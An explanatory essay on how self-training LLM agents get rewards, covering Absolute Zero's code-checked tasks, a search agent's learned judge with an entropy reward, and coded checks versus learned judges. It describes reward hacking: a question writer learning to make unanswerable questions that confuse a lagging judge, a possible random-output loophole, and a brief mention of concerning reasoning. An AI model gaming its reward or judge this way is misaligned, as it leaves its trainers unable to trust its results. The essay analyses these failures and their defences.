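Language models can also act as agents, for example by writing programs or searching for information, and researchers have begun to let them set their own tasks. Without training for this, they tend to choose poor tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) found that a small model choosing its own tasks repeated ones it had no memory of doing and defaulted to common exercises, such as writing a calculator and a leap-year checker.

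An agent that trains on its own tasks needs a reward for each one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for language models into learned reward models, rules that a program can check, and verdicts from another language model.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used rules that a program can check. One language model both proposes tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others:

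- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that produces the given output;
- the program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

Python computes the official answer, so the model never supplies it. Python also checks the solution by running it, so any input that gives the right output counts, even if it differs from the original.

The model also earns a reward for proposing good tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

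reward = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is zero for tasks that the agent always or never solves, 0.875 for a task it solves in one out of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it solves in seven out of eight. This reward serves the same purpose as a learnability test, but it measures current difficulty instead of improvement.

The formula would have a loophole if programs could behave randomly. If a program returned a random digit, the model would guess the recorded answer about one time in ten and earn a reward of 0.9 for a task that teaches it nothing. The method accepts only programs that always give the same output for the same input, and it checks this by running each program twice. Zhao and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the checking simple, but it also closes most loopholes of this kind.

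A seven-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. The benchmarks have known answers and were not used in training.

The check applies only to the answer, so the model's reasoning does not affect its reward. When the researchers trained a Llama model this way, it occasionally produced what they call concerning reasoning.

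### A judge that falls behind the agent

Running code can't verify the answers to most questions about the world. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead used a learned judge to train an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The same language model writes questions with reference answers, answers them, and judges the answers.

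They preferred a judge because it did better in a preliminary test than a rule that looked for the exact reference answer in the agent's response. The rule presumably did worse because a correct answer can be worded in several ways.

The question writer's reward depends on how much the judge's verdicts on the agent's answers vary. If the judge accepts a fraction p of the answers, the reward is the entropy

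H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest when half the answers pass, which is meant to favour questions at the edge of the agent's ability. But it can't distinguish a question of the right difficulty from one the judge doesn't understand. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Question | Judge | Share accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers correctly half the time | Accurate | 0.5 | 1.00 |
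| The agent answers correctly one time in ten | Accurate | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Nobody could answer it | Guesses | 0.5 | 1.00 |

An unanswerable question can therefore receive a higher reward than a hard but fair one. The judge must approve each question and its reference answer beforehand, but a judge that guesses will approve some bad ones.

When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's training, the questions became harder for two cycles and the agent kept up. By the third cycle, the question writer had learned to produce questions that were far too hard or unanswerable. The judge's verdicts on them became close to random, the question writer's reward went up, and the agent stopped improving. The judge may not have been completely frozen, because it shares parameters with the question writer and the agent, but it wasn't trained to judge the new questions.

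Training the judge on the questions and answers the loop was producing greatly reduced the problem, and the agent improved for longer. Progress still levelled off after several rounds. Adding real data to the judge's training in the third round raised the agent's accuracy further, though the amount was only 1% of an earlier method's training set. The questions and correct answers in this data came from outside the loop, but another language model wrote the wrong answers.

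The researchers also report that Absolute Zero stalled by the third round in their search environment. This is weak evidence about tests that run as code, since running a program can't verify a fact from Wikipedia. They tested only one small model with one search tool, so other setups may not stall by the third round. The loophole should apply more widely, because any reward for uncertain verdicts also rewards the task writer for confusing the judge.

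### Coverage and inspection

A coded condition can check only what the state records, but anyone can read it. Someone who finds a fault can fix it, rerun the corrected version on old recordings and see exactly which results change. The closed-gripper test is easy to spot in the code, and adding a minimum height for the cube, as another generated condition did, makes the test much harder to pass by accident.

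A learned judge can assess behavior that no variable records, such as whether an agent tidied a room or took a sensible route, but how it reaches a verdict is much harder to inspect. Even if it outputs an explanation, that doesn't show how it will judge the next video, and changing the rubric to fix one mistake can alter its verdicts on other skills.

Auditors usually compare a sample of a judge's verdicts with people's, but an error rate from one set of skills may not apply to another. GPT-4V made one mistake in 81 approvals on tasks that involved moving the arm to a position, but eight in 30 on the other tasks. An error rate can also stop applying over time, as happened with the search agent's judge when the questions changed.

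When some of the state is readable, a method can combine coded checks with a judge. For picking up a cube, code can check the cube's height at every step, and the judge can check from the video whether the gripper is holding it. The judge then has less to assess, and people can compare its output with a fixed check. For a skill that only the judge can assess, people need to keep labelling new attempts as the agent improves, and to keep some of those labels out of training so they can use them to test the judge.
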